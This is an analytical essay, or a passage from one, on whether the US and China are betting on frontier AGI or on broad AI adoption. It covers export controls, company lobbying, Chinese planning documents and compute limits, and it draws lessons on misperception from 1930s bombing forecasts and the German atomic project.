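Early policy mostly followed Sacks. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Anthropic, responding to the same summit, wanted more attention to "the need for democracies to keep the lead". In May the Commerce Department withdrew the diffusion rule two days before it was to take effect (Dodge and Hochberg, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, 2026).

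The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". It called for fewer regulations, faster construction of AI infrastructure, more government purchases of AI and more exports of American technology. Officials who disagreed about AGI could all support the plan, because a new data centre can either train a frontier model or serve customers abroad.

Some of the rhetoric has since moved back towards the frontier. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent said that if China pulled away on AI "then nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators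 and independent board oversight but leaves the companies to police themselves. Sacks treated the matter as settled, while Amodei, who also signed, called it only "a start".

Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The order makes American documents harder to interpret. A foreign analyst who counted references to superintelligence before and after it would find a large increase, but some of the new references might concern routine software, such as programs that sort tax forms.

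The Pentagon puts great value on having the newest models. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force that can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Graylin writes that approving a model for national security work can currently take more than 12 months, and cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for recent operations against Iran.

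He also thinks Chinese agencies face far fewer such delays. If so, American forces could be using older AI than their Chinese counterparts even while American companies have the best models, because a year of paperwork is longer than the companies' lead of a few months. The 30-day target would solve that problem, but it would leave very little time to test whether a model is reliable enough for war.

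### Export controls and what Beijing can read in them

The chip controls follow more directly from the frontier bet than any other American policy. If computing power determines who has the best model, and the best model decides the contest, then denying chips to China is worth the lost sales. If winning means market share, the controls are counterproductive because they give customers to Huawei. Sacks has argued that having Chinese AI run on American chips is better than giving China a reason to build its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided".

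American policy now reflects both views. The administration kept limits on the most advanced chips but allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip that is not its newest. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to close a gap in the law that lets Chinese companies use restricted chips remotely, in data centres outside China. The Senate had not passed the bill by May, when Anthropic was urging tighter rules. Washington's choices between protecting the lead in models and protecting chip sales have varied by product and year.

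The two camps draw opposite lessons from how close Chinese companies have stayed. Graylin says denial isn't working, because the gap between the two countries' best models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening the controls. Anthropic says Chinese companies keep up by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models, and that Washington should close these routes. It notes that US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China.

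Anthropic also cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. A few years of strict enforcement would help settle the argument. A gap that stayed at two or three months would support Graylin's view, while one that grew to a year or more would support Anthropic's.

Graylin and Anthropic also disagree about whether the controls push China to make its own chips. Graylin thinks they do, while Anthropic points out that Beijing's big semiconductor programmes began years before the controls. Both could be right, since the controls could have strengthened an existing desire for self-sufficiency. Graylin accepts that some controls could gain time if the United States and China fought.

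A person can support the controls without believing in AGI. Dodge and Hochberg want to deny China chips, tools, software and expertise as broadly as possible, but to make their argument they need only assume that AI will matter a great deal to economies and armies. They describe AI as a general-purpose capability and the contest as one between industrial bases, and they cite estimates that the West's hold on the key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years.

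Chinese officials therefore have to guess which belief motivated the controls. They might conclude that Washington expects frontier models to decide the contest and that China should build them too, in which case the controls would have encouraged the effort they were meant to prevent. Or they might see the controls as an attempt to hold back Chinese industry in general, and distrust American offers to discuss AI safety.

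Relaxing the export controls doesn't necessarily reassure Beijing, because an offer of second-best chips can look like a plan to keep China dependent. Sacks defends such sales in roughly those terms. After Washington permitted H200 exports, Beijing made Chinese companies seek approval to buy the chips. Graylin reports that, judging by remarks from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, China had bought none by the spring of 2026. Beijing may have suspected such a plan, or it may simply have wanted to protect Huawei.

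### What the companies say, and what they stand to gain

Anthropic divides the contest with China into four parts: the most capable models ("intelligence"), adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during economic change. It ranks intelligence first, arguing that better models bring the largest geopolitical changes and also win customers. But it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster. So even a company committed to the frontier bet accepts that a lead in models might not decide the contest.

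The policies the paper recommends would also help Anthropic's business. They include tighter chip controls, punishment for distillation and government promotion of American AI abroad, and the first two would weaken Chinese companies that sell cheaper models. The recommendations may still be right, but the paper is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe than it would be if following the advice cost the company money.

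Amodei's September essay proposed that AI companies slow the pace at which they improve their models, which could cost them money. They would start by having outside evaluators work inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common limits, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) explains that Amodei's plan would let American companies slow down only by as much as they were ahead, and quotes his warning that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger."

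Amodei thus treats the lead as time that can be used for safety work, as Aschenbrenner did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. He still opposed a pause and wanted Washington to maintain export controls.

Amodei fears that China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, asks what the lead is supposed to be in, since a better model does not produce drones by itself. Someone has to find the minerals, run the factories and train the units. Aschenbrenner's answer is that robots would eventually build the factories. That might solve the production problem in the long run, but it seems unlikely to happen within a lead of a few months.

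On 30 November Anthropic said it was delaying the training of its latest model over safety concerns (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). A delay is normally better evidence of sincerity than an essay because the company gives something up, but Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). Karpf had already observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. The delay suggests that Amodei takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously, but it reveals little about whether he thinks a few months' lead over China would be decisive.

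### Did the companies sell Washington the race?

Transformer argues that technology companies promoted the race with China because it helped them get what they wanted. In 2018, when the Senate questioned him about a privacy scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 a website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for claimed that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of requests that included looser copyright rules for training data. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America said it was an open secret in Washington that almost any proposal will succeed if its backers mention China.

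Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, was warning American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" as early as 2017, and saying that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. The report is good evidence that companies used the race to seek public money, but weaker evidence that they created the belief in it.

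The companies also disagreed about chip controls. Anthropic and Nvidia both invoked competition with China, but Anthropic asked for tighter controls and Nvidia asked for looser ones. Policy matched Anthropic's view more closely under Biden and Nvidia's more closely under Trump. Each administration may have listened to the companies closest to it, or it may have already had a theory and favoured companies that shared it.

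Part of the theory came from people who weren't selling AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded the think tanks CSET and RAND, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It also had links to the companies and had once given OpenAI $30 million. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, which the article discloses.

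In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it, and that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI. If they are right, Washington has less reason to hurry now. But their argument would not refute Aschenbrenner's version of the frontier bet. He wrote in 2024 that the Chinese Communist Party had yet to "wake up" to AGI, and he wanted the United States to build its lead before that happened.

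## The Chinese bet on adoption and the dispute over its AGI ambitions

Western analysts still disagree about whether China's leaders have "woken up" to AGI as Aschenbrenner expected, and much of the dispute is over a few official texts. In April 2025 the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's top leadership bodies, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi Jinping told its members that Chinese AI should be "strongly oriented toward applications", according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He listed China's advantages as abundant data, an unmatched industrial system and plenty of places to use the technology. He also said that to "win superiority" in AI, China had to make breakthroughs in basic theory and master high-end chips.

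The remarks about applications fit the adoption bet, but those about theory and chips would fit either bet, because a country also needs chips to run AI in its hospitals and factories.

### What Beijing has put in writing

The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, set numerical targets for AI adoption in August. Its AI Plus initiative aims to put AI to use in six fields, including science, industry and public governance. The council wants the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Its examples of smart devices include cars, phones, home appliances and wearables. China could therefore get much of the way to these targets as people replaced their old phones, even if its factories became no more productive.

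The State Council also wants research into better models. It supports "multi-path technology exploration", more efficient training, very large computing clusters and open-source software. A related manufacturing plan, which CSET translated, aims for factories to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models.

China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. General AI appears in only one clause, where the planners promise to encourage several new technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI" (EUCLERA's English translation). They expect valuable applications to drive improvements in models.

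Chinese planners say they will "fully implement" AI Plus, but they promise only feasibility studies for the largest computing clusters. None of the plan's 20 headline indicators measures AI capability. The closest is the share of GDP from core digital industries, which the planners aim to raise from 10.5 percent in 2024 to 12.5 percent in 2030.

Specialists disagree even about that one clause. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But the Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI". Johanna Costigan, writing in the DigiChina collection, thinks it refers to a tool's range of uses rather than to human-like intelligence. A commenter in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* adds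 that the phrase has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017. If so, the clause is less of a turning point, although inclusion in the national five-year plan still raises the phrase's status somewhat.

Chinese researchers who want to build human-level AI use the same phrase, so translation alone won't settle the matter. Costigan notes that the government's work report for 2026, which sets priorities for a single year, left out general AI. She infers that officials consider it worth pursuing but not urgent.

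The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is making its own bet on AI. It divides its modernisation into mechanisation, which means tanks, ships and aircraft; "informatisation", which links them through sensors and networks; and "intelligentisation", which adds AI and unmanned systems. Under the five-year plan, the PLA is to pursue all three together and "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces", along with ways to counter an enemy's. Janes, a defence publisher, interprets this as prioritising the shift to "intelligentised" warfare. The idea resembles Marshal Ogarkov's reconnaissance-strike complex, except that software would do more of the work of finding targets and deciding what to strike.

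A general can believe in intelligentised warfare without having any view about AGI, since a drone doesn't need general intelligence to identify a ship. The planners also want better ways to bring civilian technology into the armed forces, which fits Ding and Dafoe's argument that a strong civilian industry helps an army more than a few special weapons do. But the plan lists forces to build without giving a theory of victory, such as how they would beat an American fleet, though a public document would hardly be expected to include one.

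### Different races, or the same race by more routes

Brookings argued in March 2026 that China was making "a fundamentally different bet" from the United States. In its account, Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. They give away models that have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They also sell phones that can order food or book concert tickets without help, and they are racing to mass-produce humanoid robots.

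Chan (2026) said the same of the government in testimony to a House committee that April, arguing that Chinese policymakers want a powerful general-purpose technology, not AGI. American Affairs likewise finds that perhaps the most influential view in China is that AI is something like electricity, and cites Kai-Fu Lee's 2018 book *AI Superpowers* as the best statement of that view.

CSET agrees that China is ahead in spreading AI through society and that American companies have focused too narrowly on large language models. But it maintains that China "has by no means de-emphasized" its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI and is following several routes at once. These include large language models, brain-inspired AI, systems that combine people and machines through brain-computer interfaces, and embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world, for example in a robot or a car. Several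 leading Chinese scientists, including Ya-Qin Zhang and Tan Tieniu, think embodied AI is the most likely route to an early form of AGI.

Brookings sees China's humanoid robots as a sign that the country is competing on adoption rather than AGI, while CSET thinks they may be part of the race to AGI. If the scientists whom CSET cites are right, every robot that China puts to work would also collect data for developing more general machines, so Beijing would not have to choose between adoption and AGI.

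One could tell the two apart by looking at what the robot programmes pay for. A government that only wanted more output would fund whichever machine did each job most cheaply, while one that hoped for AGI would also fund general learning that transferred between machines. The five-year plan includes some of both, since the planners want coordinated training environments for embodied AI and want companies to bring humanoid robots to market faster.

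The Jamestown Foundation (2025) takes a stronger position than CSET. It describes frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption as two "inseparable pillars" of party policy, and argues that the AI Plus initiative made AGI-linked targets part of China's benchmarks for modernisation. The first claim is plausible, since Xi asked for both in 2025. The second seems overstated, because the numerical targets in AI Plus concern the spread of devices and agents, and a country could meet those targets with models no better than today's.

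The most recent of these assessments is *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that it is "a messy and still-developing mix" of them all. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be.

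This mixed reading fits the documents better than either extreme, but almost anything China does will be consistent with it. CNAS's claim that AGI is rising in priority is more useful because later documents could contradict it. If next year's work report mentions general AI, or if the feasibility studies for giant computing clusters lead to construction, that would support CNAS's claim. Xi's appearance at the World AI Conference in July 2026 is weaker evidence. In *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, Ma (2026) took it as a sign that Beijing was making AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy, but AI can become more important to Beijing without AGI doing so.

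CNAS also argues that a state that built AGI would not automatically dominate its rival, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power at a reasonable cost. Even so, it recommends that Washington run an exercise on how it might stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first. An American official could reasonably accept both recommendations while thinking that Beijing mainly wants AI for its factories, because the recommendations guard against what China might do later.

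### An AGI company in an adoption economy

The clearest Chinese statements about AGI come from DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that open-source AGI research would come before profit. *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (TMTPost, 2026) reported that the state-backed "Big Fund", which invests in semiconductors, was due to help lead DeepSeek's 70 billion yuan ($10 billion) funding round. A transcript of a meeting between Liang and investors leaked in July 2026. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that the company suspended a second round days after the remarks spread.

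According to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, minutes of the meeting set out a path to AGI that runs from step-by-step reasoning to agents, continuous learning, a self-improving "singularity" and finally embodied AI. The scientists CSET cites expect nearly the reverse order, in which experience in the physical world produces general intelligence. So Chinese researchers who share the goal of AGI may disagree about which projects deserve funding.

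State money in an AGI company is weaker evidence for CSET's reading than it appears, because chip policy is a simpler explanation. The Big Fund exists to build up China's chip industry, and DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips. An official who thought AGI was a fantasy might still fund such a prominent customer. Liang's view may also be unusual. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* calls it "confidently singular", in that he considers advanced machine intelligence the only problem worth solving now.

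Most Chinese companies have more ordinary reasons to follow state policy. Charles Sun, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, describes a system that uses incentives instead of direct orders. The finance ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20 percent cheaper when agencies compare bids. Some data centres that install Chinese chips reportedly pay up to 50 percent less for electricity. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the five-year plan was final, because public contracts already required it in practice. None of these incentives depends on how close a company is to AGI.

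### Conviction or a shortage of chips

Any account of Beijing's beliefs has to allow for China's limited computing power. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimate that it has roughly 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

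Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity as equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and projects 141,000 by early 2028. Anthropic cites a forecast of Huawei's output that suggests an even wider gap in chip production.

Yet Graylin cites an estimate that the best Chinese models are only two to three months behind American ones. American companies don't release everything they build, so the gap may be larger if unreleased models are included. Even so, two or three months is a surprisingly short delay for a country whose flagship site has a fourteenth of its rival's capacity.

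Part of the explanation is that Chinese companies use a lot of computing power outside China. Remote access to foreign data centres gives them the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about twelve times Horinger's capacity, and could give them 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Distillation of American models probably helps too, but Brookings considers it only a partial factor because it has limits and Chinese laboratories have published real innovations.

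Those innovations let a company train a large model with fewer calculations. A model's parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and a "mixture-of-experts" model uses only a small share of them for each fragment of text, or token. A common rule estimates the calculations needed for training as six times the number of parameters in use times the number of tokens. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) applies this rule to LongCat 2.0, which the Chinese company Meituan trained on about 35 trillion tokens. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token, so the estimate is about 10²⁵ calculations. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would have needed about 33 times as many.

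Cunningham estimates that training Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a far stronger model than LongCat, took only about 2.4 times as much computing, assuming both were trained on the same amount of text. The estimate covers only the final training run, which may account for a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model. The rest goes to experiments, where a shortage of chips would hurt most.

Scarcity therefore explains much of China's push for efficiency. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, finds the same motive in the five-year plan. The planners want to pool computing power nationally, stop local governments from building unneeded data centres, and move organisations onto shared cloud services, because scattered private data centres leave scarce chips idle. By her figures, about 28 percent of Chinese computing uses the cloud, compared with roughly 60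 percent in the United States. She adds that these reforms would help China even if the export controls ended.

The push for adoption is harder to explain by a chip shortage, because adoption uses chips too. If Beijing's top priority were frontier AI, we would expect it to ration everyday uses and concentrate its best chips in a few laboratories. Cunningham's figures suggest that it has not done much of this. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, while Meituan, a food-delivery and local-commerce company, trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. However, Meituan's chips were probably older and weaker, and DeepSeek still appears to keep Nvidia hardware for its most important training.

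But the kind of chips China can make may also favour adoption. Cunningham estimates that matching one Nvidia GB300 takes three to five Huawei chips for running a finished model, but eight to ten for training a frontier model. Training requires more calculation and constant communication between chips, while running a model depends more on memory, where Huawei is less far behind. So a government that cared equally about adoption and AGI would still get more for its money by using Huawei chips to run models for offices and factories. Heavy spending on adoption is therefore weaker evidence that China thinks adoption matters more.

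The timing gives some support to the view that China bet on adoption out of conviction. Lee compared AI to electricity in 2018, four years before the chip controls of October 2022, so the controls can't have created the idea. But hardly any government in 2018 was considering a bet on frontier language models, and Chinese officials didn't have to choose between that and adoption until later.

Beijing's response to the offer of Nvidia's H200 chips is more revealing, because this time officials had a choice. Brookings reports that they restricted imports to give priority to domestic chipmakers. CFR estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A government that expected a few months' lead to decide the contest would have found the chips very hard to turn down.

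This is probably the best evidence that Beijing has not made the American version of the frontier bet. It is not proof, because Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad, so China gave up less by refusing the H200. Leaders who expected a contest lasting decades might also have put independence from American suppliers first, even if they believed that the country with the best models would eventually win. The companies might have chosen differently. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, whenever they can get them, for at least the next few years.

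A sudden loss of computing power would test Beijing's beliefs about frontier AI as well as a sudden gain would. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a technology newsletter, reports that in November Washington and the American AI companies moved simultaneously to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. If these measures work, Chinese laboratories will need more of the domestic chip supply. Officials who privately believed frontier AI was valuable would divert chips from city services and ordinary companies to keep a few laboratories competitive, while officials who doubted its value would let the laboratories fall further behind and continue with AI Plus.

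The opposite test may come around 2028, when Beijing will have more Huawei chips to allocate, though they will still be slower than Nvidia's. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable supply to narrow from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Beijing is now studying whether giant clusters are feasible. A decision to build them and reserve them for training would be the clearest sign that it is betting on frontier AI.

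Satellite images alone will not show whether that has happened, because Huawei designed the servers at Horinger both to train large models and to run them. An analyst would need records of who booked the machines and for how long, and American intelligence agencies are more likely than think tanks to have those.

### Whether China leads in adoption

Supporters and critics of the Chinese approach often assume that China uses AI more widely than the United States does. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares three surveys that conflict on this point. The software company SAS conducted one with Coleman Parkes Research, and the others came from the consultancy McKinsey and from Microsoft.

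| Survey | What it measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use, in Greater China and North America | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The surveys disagree partly because they counted different things. An organisation can say it uses generative AI if one department does, so China could lead among organisations while a smaller share of its people used the technology. SAS also found American organisations slightly ahead in fully implementing AI, which supports that explanation. The surveys also come from different years, and adoption was rising quickly in both countries.

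China's larger population further complicates the comparison. CSIS calculates from Microsoft's percentages that about 150 million working-age people use AI in China and 58 million in the United States. A larger number of users helps companies that learn from their customers' data, but the percentage probably matters more for national productivity because it shows how much of the workforce uses AI.

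China's lead in industrial robots is much clearer. In 2024 its factories had just over two million in operation, more than five times the American total. But many industrial robots repeat a fixed movement and need no advanced AI, so the figure is a better measure of how prepared Chinese factories are for AI than of how much they use it. The United States is ahead in cloud computing, which makes it easier to deliver a new model to thousands of companies at once.

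China also has trouble getting research into companies. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, points out in the DigiChina collection that universities and state institutes produce a much greater share of scientific breakthroughs in China than in countries such as the United States. Companies know the market and have reason to exploit discoveries, but often they don't make them. The five-year plan therefore gives companies a larger role in national research. By Ding's standard, the difficulty of getting research into companies is a serious weakness, because a state that bets on adoption needs new technology to spread from its inventors to those who can use it.

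None of the three surveys shows whose models people are using. Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and CSIS says a growing number of American companies use Chinese models the same way. Surveys count this as American adoption, but Beijing also wants Chinese open-source models to spread abroad.

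## How governments misread a rival's technology

Specialists who read the same plan in the original Chinese still disagree about what its one clause on general AI means. Intelligence analysts face this problem constantly, and the political scientist Robert Jervis explained why. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), he argued that decision-makers tend to fit new information into the theories they already hold, especially when the evidence is ambiguous and they are confident in the theory.

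One experiment he cites used playing cards with the wrong colours, such as red spades. People took longer to recognise these cards than normal ones, and at first they sometimes mistook them for normal cards. Once they had identified one trick card, they spotted others much faster.

An analyst tracking a rival's AI can make the same mistake one report at a time. Suppose a satellite photographs a large new data centre in a rival country. An analyst who holds the frontier bet assumes the rival will use it to train advanced models. When a report of a big chip purchase arrives, the analyst links it to the data centre. After a year, the file holds a dozen items that all seem to point to AGI, but the analyst read most of them that way because of the first assumption. Jervis warned that such evidence gives a belief less independent support than it appears to.

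Evidence against a belief is also easier to explain away when it arrives in small pieces. *Perception*, a chapter on intelligence analysis, describes a series of drawings in which a man gradually turns into a woman. People who start with the man keep seeing a man in drawings where a newcomer would see a woman. An analyst who has followed Chinese laboratories every month since 2018 might therefore notice a change in their goals later than someone who reads only this year's documents.

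Observers can also misread a rival because they lack the right concept or fail to use it. In Jervis's account, they may never have heard of the idea, may know it but think it describes nothing real, or may accept it but not apply it to the case at hand. Before ChatGPT, most officials who had heard of AGI probably thought it described nothing real. British leaders in the 1930s knew that there had been leaders like Napoleon, but did not think Hitler was one. People take such concepts from their own country's politics, their careers and the history they remember. This helps explain mirror-imaging, because people most easily recognise what a rival is doing when someone at home is doing it too.

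Jervis thought that even careful, rational people could misread a rival. Nobody can interpret facts without a theory, and a theory that has explained a lot should not be dropped because a few reports don't fit it. Winston Churchill happened to be right about Germany, but he fitted each German action to his own beliefs just as Neville Chamberlain did.

### Two kinds of error

A government can believe it is in a race that does not exist, as Americans did in the late 1950s when they feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. It can also miss a rival's programme or misjudge its progress, as Americans had earlier with the Soviet atomic bomb.

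Jervis thought leaders exaggerated a rival's hostility more often than they overlooked it. Some officials consider suspicion part of their job, and assuming the worst feels safe. People who don't feel threatening also find it hard to believe that others fear them. Leaders tend to think a rival is more centralised and coordinated than it is, because they see its decisions but not the bargaining behind them. A state investment in DeepSeek, a city's new data centre and an army drone programme may look to an outsider like parts of one plan, even if different officials approved each for unrelated reasons.

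Exaggerating a rival's technology may still be the better policy. Jervis compared the expected harm of an unnecessary arms race with that of wrongly trusting a rival, multiplying the probability of each mistake by the harm it would do. Officials who expect the first superintelligence to give one state permanent control will consider misplaced trust so harmful that they will accept many false warnings. Officials who bet on adoption instead have less reason to accept them. But the calculation changes if hurried development is dangerous, because an unnecessary race would then do far more harm than wasting money.

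### Britain and the knock-out blow

In the 1930s many British officials expected a war with Germany to begin with a "knock-out blow", a bombing campaign heavy enough to break Britain in weeks. Their casualty forecasts were based on a 1924 Air Staff assumption, drawn from the raids of 1917–18, that each ton of bombs would cause 50 casualties. *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history of wartime social policy, recounts how departments kept multiplying this figure by rising estimates of the tonnage Germany could drop. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments did not know where the figure had come from.

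That year the Committee of Imperial Defence, planning compensation for civilians, assumed that 60 days of attack would kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. The Ministry of Health later calculated that it might need 1 million to 2.8 million hospital beds, and in April 1939 it issued a million burial forms to local authorities. By comparison, a minister told Parliament that 25 raids on the County of London in the First World War had killed 594 people and injured 1,708 (Hansard, 1937).

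Titmuss compared the forecasts with the outcome in a later chapter, *Arithmetic of Stress*.

| | Forecast before the war | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in 60 days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Civilians injured | 1.2 million in 60 days | About 235,000 in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton of bombs | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities, 1940–41 |
| Heaviest day's bombing of London | 3,500 tons | 1,184 tons, by Germany's own claim |

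The forecasters overestimated both the number of bombs and the harm from each one, and multiplying the two estimates made the error much larger. The forecasts proved too high partly because shelters and evacuation saved lives and Germany did not attack London when the war began, but Titmuss also blames uncritical use of old evidence and an inflated idea of German strength.

British airmen's faith in the bomber contributed to that inflated idea because they assumed German airmen planned to fight the same way. Armstrong's *Through a Glass Darkly* quotes the intelligence historian F. H. Hinsley, who judged that the Air Ministry's assumptions about the Luftwaffe were "so much modelled on the RAF's own plans" that the ministry neglected the intelligence it had. Armstrong adds that the ministry seems to have discouraged official criticism of the knock-out blow.

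German doctrine gave bombers a broader set of tasks. According to Williamson Murray's history *The Luftwaffe*, under the 1935 manual on air war, the air force was to win control of the air, support the army and navy, attack enemy industry, and cut off the enemy's front from its homeland. Attacks on industry might take too long to help the other services, so the manual limited them to certain situations, such as a stalemate. Much of this was due to geography, since Germany expected to fight on land from the first day, and bombing London would not help if enemy armies had overrun Silesia or the Rhineland.

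Historians disagree about how central army support was to German air doctrine. *Airpower in 20th Century* treats it as the pivotal point. Murray objects that many senior German airmen believed in strategic bombing and lacked only the engines, fuel and money for it. In 1933, one planner proposed a fleet of 400 four-engine bombers to deter France and Poland.

General Felmy, who planned the air war against Britain, admitted in 1939 that the Luftwaffe had none of the prerequisites for a successful campaign. But he had noticed the panic in London during the Munich crisis of September 1938, and took this fear of bombing as evidence that a massive attack might break British resistance. British officials seem to have misjudged Germany's capabilities and its first moves more than they misjudged the aims of some of its airmen.

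The British had a chance to check the theory against the war in Spain. In 1937 the services set up a joint committee to study the air war there, in which aircraft mostly attacked troops on the ground. The Air Ministry was suspicious from the start. When the Admiralty proposed the study, one air officer wrote that the Admiralty might be looking for support for the view that people exaggerated the effects of bombing. Service chiefs read the reports and decided that Spain was a poor guide to a war between "first-class powers".

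After reports that 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona, the Air Raid Precautions Department raised its estimate of casualties per ton from 50 to 72. Taken together, British officials accepted the Spanish evidence that supported the theory of a knock-out blow from the air and discounted the evidence that did not. Different departments made these two judgements, so no single official was necessarily inconsistent.

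The same theory caused them to overlook problems. Some historians think dismissing the lessons of the Spanish Civil War left the RAF unprepared for Germany's combination of tanks and aircraft in France in 1940. At home, officials had planned for mass burials but not for mass homelessness, and its scale surprised them. Bombing drove 35 people from their homes for every civilian it killed.

Wark (2010) argues in *The Ultimate Enemy* that faulty intelligence assessments did much to shape appeasement. According to a review on the publisher's page, he describes how British agencies badly underestimated German rearmament, then wildly overestimated it, and on the eve of war decided largely on faith that Britain would win. A government that discovers it has misjudged a rival may therefore overcorrect.

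### The German atomic bomb

Unlike the bombers that Britain feared, the German atomic bomb never existed. The United States and Britain raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, but by 1942 Germany had given its own bomb project a low priority.

The Allies had good reason to worry about a German atomic bomb. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists, had stayed in Germany. In August 1939, Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Germany later sought large amounts of heavy water from a plant in occupied Norway. Its physicists wanted the heavy water for an experimental reactor, but a reactor could also be a step towards a bomb, so the evidence was consistent with either research or a weapons programme.

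In 1942 the German army concluded that an atomic bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the nuclear project. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, met Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues that June. Speer recalled in his memoirs that they asked for so little money he offered them more. Reactor research continued on a small scale. The American project, which came under army control that year, eventually cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people.

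American scientists thought that an atomic bomb was possible and would be decisive, and they expected German scientists to have reached the same conclusion. Many German scientists had at least concluded that a bomb was physically possible. The main difference was that German officials expected the war to end before a bomb was ready. A government today could likewise believe that superintelligence would be decisive but spend its money elsewhere because it thought superintelligence was decades away. An analyst who knew only about the first belief would predict that government's behaviour badly.

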